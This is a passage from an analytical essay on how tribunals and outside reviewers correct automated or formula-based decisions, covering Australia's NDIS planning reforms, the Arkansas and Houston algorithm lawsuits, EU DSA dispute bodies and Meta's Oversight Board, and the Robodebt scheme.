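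The role of medical evidence is also less clear than it first seemed. At the 2025 briefing, a manager said that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence when developing plans. The August paper gives it a larger role, because the assessor will need to check for relevant professional reports before deciding on most of the targeted assessments. The neurologist's letter could therefore get the claimant a seizure assessment, but a figure in it such as "12 hours a week" might still not affect the budget.

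### What the 2026 Act changed

Parliament created the new planning method in 2024 and amended the scheme again in 2026. According to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), the latest bill passed on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day. It lets the agency automate decisions, makes it harder to have a plan reassessed, and reverses several court rulings that favoured participants.

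The NDIS bill's provisions on automation are narrower than headlines about computer-generated plans might suggest. *NDIS ‘Future Generations’ Bill* (2026), an explainer by the Justice and Equity Centre, an Australian legal centre, describes the bill as the government introduced it in May. That version authorised computers to accept or reject payment claims and to approve old-style plans. The government said it would use the power to approve plans only to group certain supports within a plan. The minister can authorise more uses later, and the government has mentioned new-style planning as one of them.

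The May bill let the agency override incorrect automated decisions. If a computer makes "evaluative judgements", the bill required the agency to publish a description of how it was programmed to make them. The agency also had to tell people when a computer made certain decisions about them and report each year on the kinds of automation it used. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), written for the Senate, still listed protections on automation and these published descriptions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the amendments that the government moved in the Senate the day before the bill passed, and it lists no amendments about automated decisions.

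A published procedure could be very useful in an appeal, because it might show the claimant that the computer treats daytime and night-time seizures the same way. The power to override would probably help less, because it applies to incorrect decisions. If a computer follows the budget rules exactly and leaves somebody 12 hours short, the agency can say the decision is correct. The override may not even apply to new plans at first. The NDIA insists that the new planning method "is not an automated system", because trained people do the assessments and a delegate approves the result.

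The limits on reassessment may affect more people. Participants used to be able to ask for a reassessment at any time. Now they need a significant and ongoing change in their abilities and support needs, or in their living, work, education or family arrangements. Someone whose budget was too low from the start, but whose seizures haven't got worse, seems to have no grounds for asking. That makes the appeal against the original budget much more important, because it may be the last chance for years to correct the mistake. The Senate did add a protection for participants who ask for a reassessment. If the agency doesn't answer within 90 days, the request counts as refused and the participant can seek a review.

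The Act also limits what the tribunal can achieve under the old method. The minister can now cut funding for some groups of supports by a set percentage across the scheme. In one government example, quoted by the Justice and Equity Centre, a participant reasonably needs $44,000 of community support but can spend only $30,000. Nobody can appeal against the cut, so a tribunal finding that the participant needs $44,000 would not restore the missing $14,000. Help at home with things like eating and dressing is exempt, which should protect most of the care-hours claimant's award.

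Parliament allowed some exceptions to these calculations. People who need continuous 24-hour care can ask the agency to raise their funding after one of these cuts. In new-style plans, the agency can use its judgment to reduce a calculated budget if the participant has received compensation, a power that the department calls "very narrow". So the government already accepts that an official should sometimes depart from a calculated figure. The exceptions cover compensation, emergencies and round-the-clock care, but apparently not ordinary needs that the tool has measured badly.

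The rules that will settle most of this are unfinished. In August the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was still asking the public when the NDIA should arrange a replacement assessment. Its *New Framework Planning and NDIS Supports Consultation* (2026) closed on 14 October 2026 and promised drafts of all eight planning rules later in the year. The government postponed the first plans from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027 to allow more testing. The NDIA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) for September says the agency had completed more than 3,000 simulated assessments. All participants are due to move to the new method by December 2030. According to the Justice and Equity Centre, they can't appeal against the decision to move them.

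### How often appeals change plans now

In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the NDIA to the tribunal, 76% more than the year before. The agency's decision changed in 73% of them, according to Lyons's report on the staff briefing. The number of cases has kept rising, and National Legal Aid's *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026) says appeals have more than doubled since 2023–24.

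The 73% is high, but it doesn't show that most NDIS plans are wrong, because there was only about one new case for every 105 participants and people with strong evidence are more likely to appeal. The figure also doesn't show how often the agency conceded before a hearing, or how much each decision changed. A participant who asked for 12 extra hours and settled for two would presumably count as a change.

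Still, judging by the figure, much depends on the new rules. Now, new medical evidence can persuade the agency or the tribunal to fund a specific support. Under the new method, the same evidence will have to show that the assessor recorded something wrongly, that the delegate misapplied a rule, or that one of the exceptions applies. Some of today's successful appeals would meet one of those conditions, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

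If the rate of changed decisions falls after 2027, the government could say the new assessments are more accurate, and critics could say the tribunal has lost the power to correct them. Britain's switch from immigration appeals to internal reviews left the same uncertainty. To tell the explanations apart, independent clinicians could assess a sample of participants, including some who never appealed, and compare the hours they recommend with the tool's. The simulated assessments would have been a convenient place to start.

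### Arkansas and Houston

Two American disputes show other ways in which a tool can limit the people who review its results.

In Arkansas, nurses used to visit disabled people at home and judge for themselves how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state began to put the nurses' answers through the formula that cut so many people's care. The formula sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. The nurses still met everyone in person, but they could no longer add hours for something the formula undervalued.

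A hearing officer in such a system can correct a wrongly recorded answer and run the formula again. If the answers are right but the formula gives them too little weight, the officer can do nothing unless the law also allows the officer to set the result aside. The fourth row of the NDIS table shows the same problem.

The people who sued in Arkansas made progress by challenging the rule itself. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the agency from using the formula on them, because the agency had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. The court objected to how the state had adopted the formula and didn't decide how many hours anybody needed. A state can sometimes answer such an objection by adopting the same formula again with better notice.

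Australia has avoided this mistake by consulting on the method and writing it into published rules. The tribunal will be able to follow the calculation and find errors in how the agency applied it. But the rules also make the calculation harder to set aside, because a court might strike down a formula that an agency adopted improperly, while a tribunal has to apply a valid rule even if it produces too few hours.

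In the Houston case, the city's school district bought scores that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used them to help decide which teachers to keep. The company that calculated the scores kept its formula secret, so teachers couldn't check their own results. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

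The district had also told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one person's score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. This link between scores worried the judge more than the cost did, because a mistake about one teacher could make other teachers' scores wrong too.

An outside reviewer in Houston with the power to replace the employment decision could have ignored the score and decided from classroom observations that a teacher should keep the job. But even with the power to replace the score, the reviewer could not have calculated a correct one without the company's formula and every other teacher's records.

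NDIS budgets are easier to correct individually. The calculation uses one person's answers, prices and circumstances, so giving a claimant 32 hours doesn't change anybody else's result. The NDIS tribunal will be able to see the formula and recalculate a single budget, which a reviewer in Houston could not have done. The tribunal can't award 32 hours because of a legal choice, which Parliament could change without redesigning the tool.

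### Would a limited exception defeat the purpose?

The government has serious reasons for binding the tribunal. The January fact sheet says the NDIS has no standard way to record people's needs, which has led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. Appeals can be difficult, costly and slow. The NDIA also says a standard assessment will save participants the time and money they now spend on medical reports. This is a fair point, because relying on such reports favours people who can afford good ones.

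The other reason is cost. The scheme pays out more than $50 billion a year, and in January 2026 Australia's national, state and territory leaders agreed to cut its annual cost growth to 5–6% or lower. If tribunal members could add hours whenever they found a claimant persuasive, the government would have less control over that growth, and two people with the same needs could again receive different budgets.

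Parliament could give the tribunal a much narrower power. For example, the tribunal could depart from the calculated hours only if:

- the evidence shows a specific need that the assessment can't record or the budget rules clearly underfund;
- an independent clinician, whom the tribunal chooses and the agency pays, confirms the need and estimates the hours; and
- the tribunal changes only the affected support, uses the standard prices and publishes its reasons.

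The care-hours claimant could meet these conditions if the seizure assessment included no questions about supervision at night. Simply thinking that 20 hours was too few would not be enough. Paying for the clinician with public money would also reduce the advantage of people who can buy their own reports.

Such a power would make the scheme somewhat less uniform, because clinicians can disagree about similar people. But the tool isn't consistent in the most important sense if it gives 20 hours both to somebody who needs 20 and to somebody who needs 32. The department says its testing should ensure that people with similar needs get similar budgets and that budgets reflect those needs. A limited exception would give up a little of the first aim to better meet the second, and only where the tool had demonstrably failed.

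The direct cost would probably be small. Suppose participants bring 7,000 appeals a year, and a tenth of them lead to an extra 12 hours of care a week at $70 an hour. Each successful appeal would add about $43,700 a year, and all 700 would add about $31 million. If every increase lasts five years, the annual cost would eventually reach about $153 million, or 0.3% of a $50 billion scheme. The price and the success rate are invented, but even three times as many successes would cost less than 1% of the scheme.

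The indirect cost could be far larger. If each successful appeal led the agency to give the same increase to 20 other people with the same problem, the annual cost would reach about $3.2 billion, or more than 6% of the scheme. I suspect this is closer to what worries the government, and it is a legitimate worry. But those other people would be getting more money because the tool had underestimated their needs too. If the country can't afford to meet those needs, ministers could openly set lower amounts in the rules instead of relying on an assessment that fails to record the needs.

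The effect on disputes is harder to predict. Some participants who would otherwise have given up would appeal, and lawyers would argue about whether a need was specific enough. But a tribunal that can only order another assessment may see the same person again when the second result is no better. The government evidently expects appeals to continue, since it has committed $14.7 million over two years from 2026–27 to legal help for people who bring them. Some of that money will pay lawyers to win new assessments in cases the tool can't assess correctly.

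An independent review of the changes must begin in October 2027 and must consider review and appeal rights. The earliest new plans will be only about six months old by then, and cases at the old general tribunal took longer than that on average, so the reviewers may have almost no finished appeals to study. They could learn more if the agency recorded, from the first plan, every case in which an assessor, a delegate or the tribunal accepted that somebody had a need that the budget rules could not fund.

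## How platforms respond to binding and advisory reviewers

An Australian tribunal's order binds the agency, even where the rules leave the tribunal little room to correct the result. Social media users in Europe can also take a decision to an outside reviewer, but the company may lawfully ignore the reviewer's decision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has set up its own reviewer and promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. The European reviewers and Meta's both deal with decisions that come largely from automated systems, so comparing their records gives some idea of how much it matters whether a ruling is binding.

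### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to review their own decisions when users complain. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body, which must be independent and know the subject. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, and some of these writers work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin.

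People and organisations can complain if a platform restricts their post or account, or if it leaves up a post they reported. They can choose any body that covers their kind of dispute. The service costs them little or nothing because the platforms pay for it. The body should decide within 90 days.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, decides whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account, and then upholds or overturns the platform's decision. Its rulings are advisory. Article 21 requires platforms only to "engage, in good faith" with the dispute body. If the care-hours claimant had a reviewer like this, the reviewer could agree that the decision was wrong and the claimant could still get only 20 hours.

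Keeping these decisions advisory makes some sense. The user picks the reviewer and the platform pays, so a body that wants more cases has a reason to please users. Binding decisions would make any such bias more harmful. A user who wins an advisory decision can still go to court, though few people will sue over a deleted photograph.

Internal review corrects far more decisions than the dispute bodies do. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30%. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of those they closed. According to the platforms' own reports, which Maynard totals in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the platforms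 reversed 39% of 45.3 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

A dispute body usually needs to see the post. If a platform doesn't send it within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging whether the platform was right. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible, and made about 10,300 decisions. Of these decisions, 72% were made by default. The Centre overturned the platform after seeing the content in 17% and upheld it in 12%.

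Users won about 88% of the decisions overall and 59% of those in which somebody looked at the content. The second figure is more informative. The results also depend on the type of dispute.

| What the platform did | Disputes | Centre saw the content | Overturned when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left up a reported post | More than 3,200 decided | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a post | Nearly 1,800 decided | Nearly 600 | 52% |
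| Suspended an account | More than 5,000 eligible | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The pattern in the third column arises because the Centre can open the link to a post that is still online if the platform doesn't reply, but only the platform can show it a deleted post or the material that led to a suspension. Reviewers therefore see the least evidence in disputes over suspensions, where users lose the most, since a suspension can cut them off from friends, photographs and income.

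When platforms don't send the Centre material, they sometimes say they can't find it. YouTube said the Centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, but it has since signed a data-sharing agreement and sent its first posts. Overall, though, the share of the Centre's decisions that are defaults has grown. Figures reported by RTÉ imply that it was about half in the Centre's first months. Most of the rise is probably because the Centre began taking suspension disputes in June 2025.

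A default is usually meant to pressure a party to respond, as the Canadian court's deadline did in *Meneen*. But a platform loses almost nothing by staying silent under Article 21, because a default decision there puts no such pressure on it.

However, automatic restoration could bring back accounts that were rightly suspended, some of them fraudulent. In the few suspension disputes it could examine, the Centre agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time. If those cases were typical, restoring an account whenever a platform failed to send its material would bring back about two rightly suspended accounts for each wrongly suspended one. They may not be typical, because platforms may have sent material mainly when they were confident in their decisions. Fining platforms for failing to send material would put pressure on them without restoring rightly suspended accounts.

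### How often platforms comply

User Rights asks platforms what they did after each decision, and Eder and colleagues report the results for 2025. In 64.9% of cases, the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

This measure includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing needed to change, and cases where the platform gave way early, so it isn't quite a compliance rate. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta, either because the platform gave way early or because it carried out a decision in their favour.

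Platforms sometimes reverse a decision before the outside reviewer rules on it. These early reversals made up 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. They resolved more than half of the disputes at one platform but only about 2% at another. An outsider's question can evidently be enough to make a company reconsider, much as some insurers change their decision before an independent doctor rules.

Platforms have a worse record on reported posts that they left online. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, took more than 1,000 such posts, mostly alleged hate speech, to Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre disagreed with the platforms' decisions to leave the posts up in 68% of cases. It knows of only "a handful" of its decisions that the platforms carried out. They rejected the others or didn't respond.

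TikTok was one of those platforms, which is hard to reconcile with its 90% at User Rights. It may treat the two bodies differently, or be more willing to restore posts than to remove them. The two bodies also count different things, and platforms don't give the Centre consistent information about what they do with its decisions. The three groups' cases make up over a third of the cases in which the Centre saw the content. Campaigners choose their examples carefully, so the Centre's 59% doesn't measure how often platforms get ordinary decisions wrong.

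Another campaign group, HateAid, tested the system between April 2024 and July 2025. It reported 301 posts it considered criminal on five large platforms, made 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to four dispute bodies, according to its submission to the German parliament's lobby register. HateAid's *Rights Without Reach* (2025) concludes that there were "serious deficiencies" in how the platforms applied the new rules.

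Some individuals do benefit. After a Romanian user complained to the Centre about a suspension for hate speech, TikTok followed the Centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the penalty. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained about Facebook's removal of a nude photograph that complied with the rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, while under heavy criticism for how it handled users' data and hate speech. The Board took its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members, who include academics and journalists from around the world, decide whether Meta's treatment of a post fits the company's rules, stated values and human rights commitments.

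The Board's charter requires Meta to restore or remove the post as the Board decides. The Board can also recommend changes to rules and systems, which Meta must answer within 60 days but need not accept. The Board's power over posts comes from Meta's promise to comply, whereas the dispute bodies operate under a statute but can't issue binding decisions.

Meta has kept its promise to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on posts, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years. The Board has issued few rulings, though. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* counted just over 200 published decisions by December 2025, some of which had taken most of a year. By comparison, in February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules alone.

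The Board's recommendations could reach many more people. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, states that the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. The Board's five-year review says that Meta has "implemented" 75% of more than 300. Earlier in 2025, the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave a similar figure, 74% of 317, but that included recommendations still in progress and others that Meta described as work it already did. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80%, which covers recommendations that Meta has committed to implementing and those whose feasibility it has only agreed to explore. The share that Meta has fully carried out must be lower than any of these percentages.

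The Board has its own data team and asks Meta for proof that it has carried out recommendations. The Board and Meta can disagree about what counts as finished. After Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what spread on its platforms, the Board recommended that the replacement be at least as good. It would consider this done when a survey showed that at least 75% of a representative sample of users could continue their research. In its list for the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation "complete" and partly implemented. It pointed to new features and conversations with users, but reported no survey.

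### A cartoon, a cancer campaign and missing data

One ruling, on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, led Meta to change an automated system. Meta keeps a bank of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and software removes any matching post. A reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. Restoring one person's post would not have stopped the software from deleting everyone else's copies, so the Board urged Meta to recheck images that led to many successful appeals and quickly remove the harmless ones from the bank. Meta set up a team to manage the bank better and introduced a way to detect sudden spikes in wrongly matched images.

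This is about the easiest kind of error to correct at its source, because the fault was a single entry and successful appeals showed which one. A model that misjudges a whole category of pictures is harder to correct because there is no single entry to delete.

In one of the Oversight Board's first cases, Meta's automated systems had removed an Instagram post that showed breast cancer symptoms, although Meta's nudity rules allowed such pictures. Meta restored the post once the Board took up the case. The binding ruling of January 2021 therefore did nothing more for the user, and any wider effect depended on the advice that came with it.

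Meta accepted a recommendation to improve how its software recognised words written over an image, and deployed the change that July. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) estimates that over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed. The Board cites another Meta figure, 1,000 posts, for a four-week period that began a few days before those 30 days ended. Neither figure shows how many posts the reviewers kept, or how many cancer posts the software still removed.

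The Board had also asked Meta to continually check a representative sample of automated removals, so that it could reverse mistakes and learn from them. This resembles the random review that Hausman proposed for immigration cases, and it would have helped answer both questions. Meta combined the idea with its work on text in images, but the Oversight Board considers in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) that Meta never addressed it. Meta also declined to guarantee a human reviewer to everyone who appeals an automated nudity decision, saying that most already get one unless its reviewers are too busy.

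The 2025 ruling covered 15 more breast cancer posts, from users in 11 countries, that Meta had wrongly removed in late 2024. Some showed drawings of symptoms and others mastectomy scars. Meta restored all 15 after the Board asked about them. Nearly four years after the Board had identified this kind of mistake, people still needed its attention to get such mistakes corrected. The 15 cases don't prove that the 2021 change failed, because nobody outside Meta knows how many similar posts the company handled correctly.

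The Board got even less from Meta in a case about American posts on abortion. Meta had wrongly removed posts from both sides of the debate under its rules against violence and incitement. The Board recommended that Meta regularly publish the data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces those rules. In December 2025, Oversight Board staff reported that Meta still had not provided the data. Without it, users cannot tell whether the mistakes were isolated or whether Meta has fixed their cause.

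### How much binding force explains

Meta obeys the Board on posts, while its platforms end up where User Rights thinks they should in only about 13% of cases. This gap may partly reflect how the two reviewers were set up and how many cases they get. Meta designed the Board, agreed to its powers and sends it a few dozen cases a year. User Rights works under a law that Meta didn't choose, and received 8,749 cases in 2025, about half of them inadmissible. A company could find it easy to follow 40 rulings a year that the press may report, and be much less willing to handle thousands that nobody will notice.

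The Board's binding power is also not tested in many cases. In what the Board calls summary decisions, such as the 15 cancer posts, Meta has already reversed its decision before the ruling. The threat of a binding decision may persuade Meta, or the question may reach an employee who can see the mistake. User Rights also gets early reversals without any binding power, though rarely at some platforms.

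TikTok's record is the best evidence that advisory decisions can work. TikTok faces the same law as Meta and often the same dispute bodies, yet its results at User Rights are several times better. A different mix of disputes could explain some of the difference, but the company's policy seems to matter at least as much as the legal status of the decision.

Comparing the Board's two powers avoids some of these problems, because the company and the reviewer are the same in both cases. Meta follows all the rulings on posts and a smaller share of the recommendations. But restoring a post requires almost nothing from Meta, while a recommended permanent audit requires staff and may produce embarrassing results. If the recommendations were binding, Meta might dispute what each one required, as it already disputes when one is complete.

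Binding force probably matters most for decisions that a company understands and could easily carry out but would rather ignore. Platforms ignored decisions of this kind when they left up hundreds of posts that the Centre had found to break the rules. The EU could test this by making decisions binding for one category, such as removed posts that a dispute body has seen, and comparing compliance before and after. Platforms already have to publish the share of dispute bodies' decisions they implement, so regulators could check those reports against the bodies' own records.

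Even then, a binding decision would apply the platform's rules, which the platform can rewrite. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech without warning the Board. Three months later the Board complained that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). A divided Board then agreed with Meta's decision to leave up posts about transgender people in two closely watched cases.

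### Is it mostly for show?

Some critics think that review which changes little is for show. The company can point to hearings, independent experts and published reasons, and people may conclude that it is being held to account even though it keeps its power over the rules and the software. Platformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, once saw the Board as a shield against regulation, and argues that five years of "pretending to be a court" have brought users little justice.

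The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, partly agrees. He told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on individual posts meant much by themselves, and that they are useful mainly when the Board links them to wider problems. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board, thinks its funding makes members less willing to push back. Meta pays into a trust and can't withdraw the money if it dislikes a ruling, which protects members from one kind of pressure. But the trust covers costs only up to 2027, so the Board will need more money from Meta.

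Euronews (2024) reported that Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-time grant from the trust that funds the Board. The Centre has since criticised Meta by name for withholding material in thousands of suspension disputes, so the grant doesn't seem to have stopped it from criticising the company publicly.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a version of the argument that would apply even if the Board were fearless. Abiri argues that court-like procedures can justify how a company moderates speech, but not why it should have so much power over speech. Abiri wants remedies that correct both "outcomes and rules", and rules that come from institutions the public already accepts. Even if Meta obeyed the Board perfectly, its rules would still not come from such institutions.

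Klonick nevertheless thinks the Board was worth creating. A campaign group in a country that Meta's executives rarely thought about used to need a contact at the company to raise a problem, and now it can do so publicly through the Board. Carozza thinks the Board does most good outside the United States. The cartoon ruling also improved a system that affects people who have never heard of the Board.

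Hughes (2026) makes a similar case for the dispute bodies in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, arguing that their decisions build up evidence of which harmful posts platforms keep missing. EU regulators can then use that evidence when they examine whether platforms are controlling serious risks. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe and was the Board's founding director, so this is not a neutral view, but the Centre did give regulators its findings from the three groups' cases in 2026. The DSA also lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions among the ways a large platform can reduce such risks, which gives regulators a reason to ask why a company hasn't carried them out.

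The criticism that advisory review is only for show is therefore weaker where a decision creates a record that someone with real power might use. That criticism is hard to rebut for account suspensions. The Centre takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute, and a user who waits that long for a default decision may still be locked out and never learn whether the platform had a good reason.

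## Whether corrections reach the rule or the model

After the Oversight Board's ruling on the Colombian cartoon, Meta could fix its software by removing one image from a bank, because successful appeals had shown which image was wrong. Most faults are harder to trace. In the care-hours case, a tribunal's award of 32 hours would lead to a better form only if people at the agency took several more steps:

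1. Somebody records why the tribunal changed the award. "Appeal allowed" isn't enough, because the record has to mention that the form has no place for night-time seizures.
2. Somebody groups the case with others like it, so that five appeals about seizures look like one problem.
3. Somebody who understands the tool finds the fault, which could be in the form, the formula or the instructions to staff.
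4. Somebody with the authority and the money changes the form and the formula.
5. The agency finds the people who received too little under the old form and decides their awards again.

Different people usually do these jobs. Lawyers read the rulings, a contractor maintains the formula, and a minister controls the budget. If each step had an 80% chance of following the one before, all five would happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, a single manager might get all five done if determined, or could stop the process at any step if reluctant. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example of officials stopping the process.

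### How averaging created debts

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly and reduces them when the person earns more. From 2015 the government looked for past overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with the totals their employers had sent to the tax office. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the president of the tribunal that heard the appeals, describes the calculation. The two departments that handled benefits divided the employer's total by the number of fortnights it covered and treated the average as the person's income in each one.

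Suppose a casual worker stays employed by one employer all year. They earn $2,000 in each of 13 busy fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when they claim a benefit of $500 and truthfully report no income. They owe nothing, but the department averages the employer's total of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 (these figures are simplified), the department concludes that it should have paid $75 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,525, and a 10% "recovery fee" brings it to about $6,078.

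Averaging doesn't harm someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out on the policy website Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to get a wrong result, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

When the department matched tax data before Robodebt, an official examined the cases that looked most like overpayments, and often asked the person and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the difference, usually online and sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they didn't reply, or their explanation wasn't accepted, the department raised a debt. It could then cut their current benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors. According to The New Daily's *Official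 never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the government took more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

The law required the department to use the income a person actually received each fortnight, except as a last resort in very rare circumstances. The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income didn't fit the legislation. So some officials knew about the fault before any tribunal found it.

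### What the tribunal decided

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, a merits tribunal with two tiers for social security cases. Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members questioned averaging as proof of someone's income or debt in 431 decisions, about 79% of these decisions, and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the best-known decision in March 2017. He first sent the department questions about the law and invited it to the hearing, but nobody from the department came. Its written submissions left two questions unanswered and didn't address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a legal debt, and he set aside the department's decision. It was one of five such rulings he made that year, according to The Canberra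 Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

After setting a debt aside, the tribunal could send the case back for the department to recalculate, perhaps from old payslips, or cancel the debt at once. The choice mattered a great deal to the person but didn't affect the scheme, because either order covered only that person's debt and the department could go on averaging everyone else's income.

First-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. The department could have asked for a second review, and the tribunal would usually have published that decision, but the department never challenged an adverse first-tier decision. The department's lawyers concluded that the members had made no legal error. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation against challenging one decision, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine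 the whole scheme.

In later cases, the department also didn't tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, although the government's rules for its own conduct in litigation required it to. A member could hear a Robodebt appeal without knowing that colleagues had already rejected the method. The department justified carrying on by pointing out that members didn't all agree. This was a poor excuse for ignoring 431 decisions, but it shows a weakness of case-by-case review. When many people decide similar cases in private, an agency can nearly always find some decisions in its favour.

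The head of the department had a legal duty to consider relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody passed these ones on. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the key 2017 ruling. The New Daily reports that about 13,000 tribunal decisions arrived each year. At that rate, the 431 would have been roughly one in 200, so a busy official might well have missed the pattern, though the lawyer who wrote the May 2018 recommendation had clearly noticed it.

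Going to court didn't settle the question immediately either. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In 2019, after government lawyers advised that the scheme was probably unlawful, the department dropped her debt but left everyone else's in place. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department avoided a ruling on averaging this way and continued the scheme for months.

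The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's March ruling. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to an overview of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry.

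That last step was easier than it would be in most schemes because the government only had to cancel the debts. The care-hours agency, for example, would have to work out how many hours each person should have received.

A different order from Carney would probably not have ended the scheme in 2017, because even a direction to recalculate without averaging would have covered only one debt. Publishing the decision or appealing it to a court would have been more likely to end it. But the government kept the scheme going despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, so publicity might not have been enough without a court's judgment.

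### What Australia changed afterwards

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments set up systems to identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that it let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind them. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

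Several provisions of the 2024 Act that created the Administrative Review Tribunal were direct responses to Robodebt. The table compares them with what went wrong.

| What went wrong | What the Act now provides | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-tier decisions were private | The tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant or important for policy | The president may not notice one |
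| The department stayed away from Carney's hearing | The tribunal can order an agency to attend | The department still usually takes no part in first reviews |
| Members disagreed about averaging | A senior panel can issue a guidance decision | The Act restricts access to the panel in social security cases |
| The head of the department didn't hear about the rulings | The president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems | They don't have to act |
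| No outside body investigated the pattern | The Administrative Review Council can investigate, and its reports go to Parliament | The Council can only recommend changes |

The Council monitored Australia's system for reviewing government decisions until the government stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt was starting. It has since been revived, and its members now include the tribunal's president, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

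Kyrou is confident that these provisions together would prevent another scheme like Robodebt, but only hopes that under such an Act the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017. The president could have sent the next case about averaging to the senior panel, ordered the department to take part and published the result. At the same time, the president could have warned ministers and asked the Council to investigate. The department might have settled the case to avoid a ruling, as it later did with Masterton, but a settlement would not have stopped the warning or the request to the Council.

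That was in March 2024, when the bill was still before Parliament and would have abolished the two tiers of social security review. Parliament then kept them. The Act limits sending these cases to the senior panel, and the department is absent from first reviews, so the route Kyrou described may be hardest to use in the kind of case that inspired it. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* asks whether those limits are appropriate and what effect the department's absence has. The attorney-general requested the inquiry in March 2025, and the Council took submissions until 26 September.

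The Act does at least require the tribunal's annual report to summarise what the tribunal did to identify systemic problems and whom it told, so Parliament can ask a minister what happened next. But a minister who wants to keep a scheme can give an unhelpful answer. According to a summary of the commission's report released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, preventing another Robodebt will depend on "the will of the government of the day".

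### Feedback to judges

The US Social Security Administration has tried to learn from its mistakes on a much larger scale. Its Appeals Council reviews decisions by the agency's disability judges before claimants can go to court. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the Council began collecting data in a standard form after the agency moved to electronic files. It used the data to give judges feedback and improve their training.

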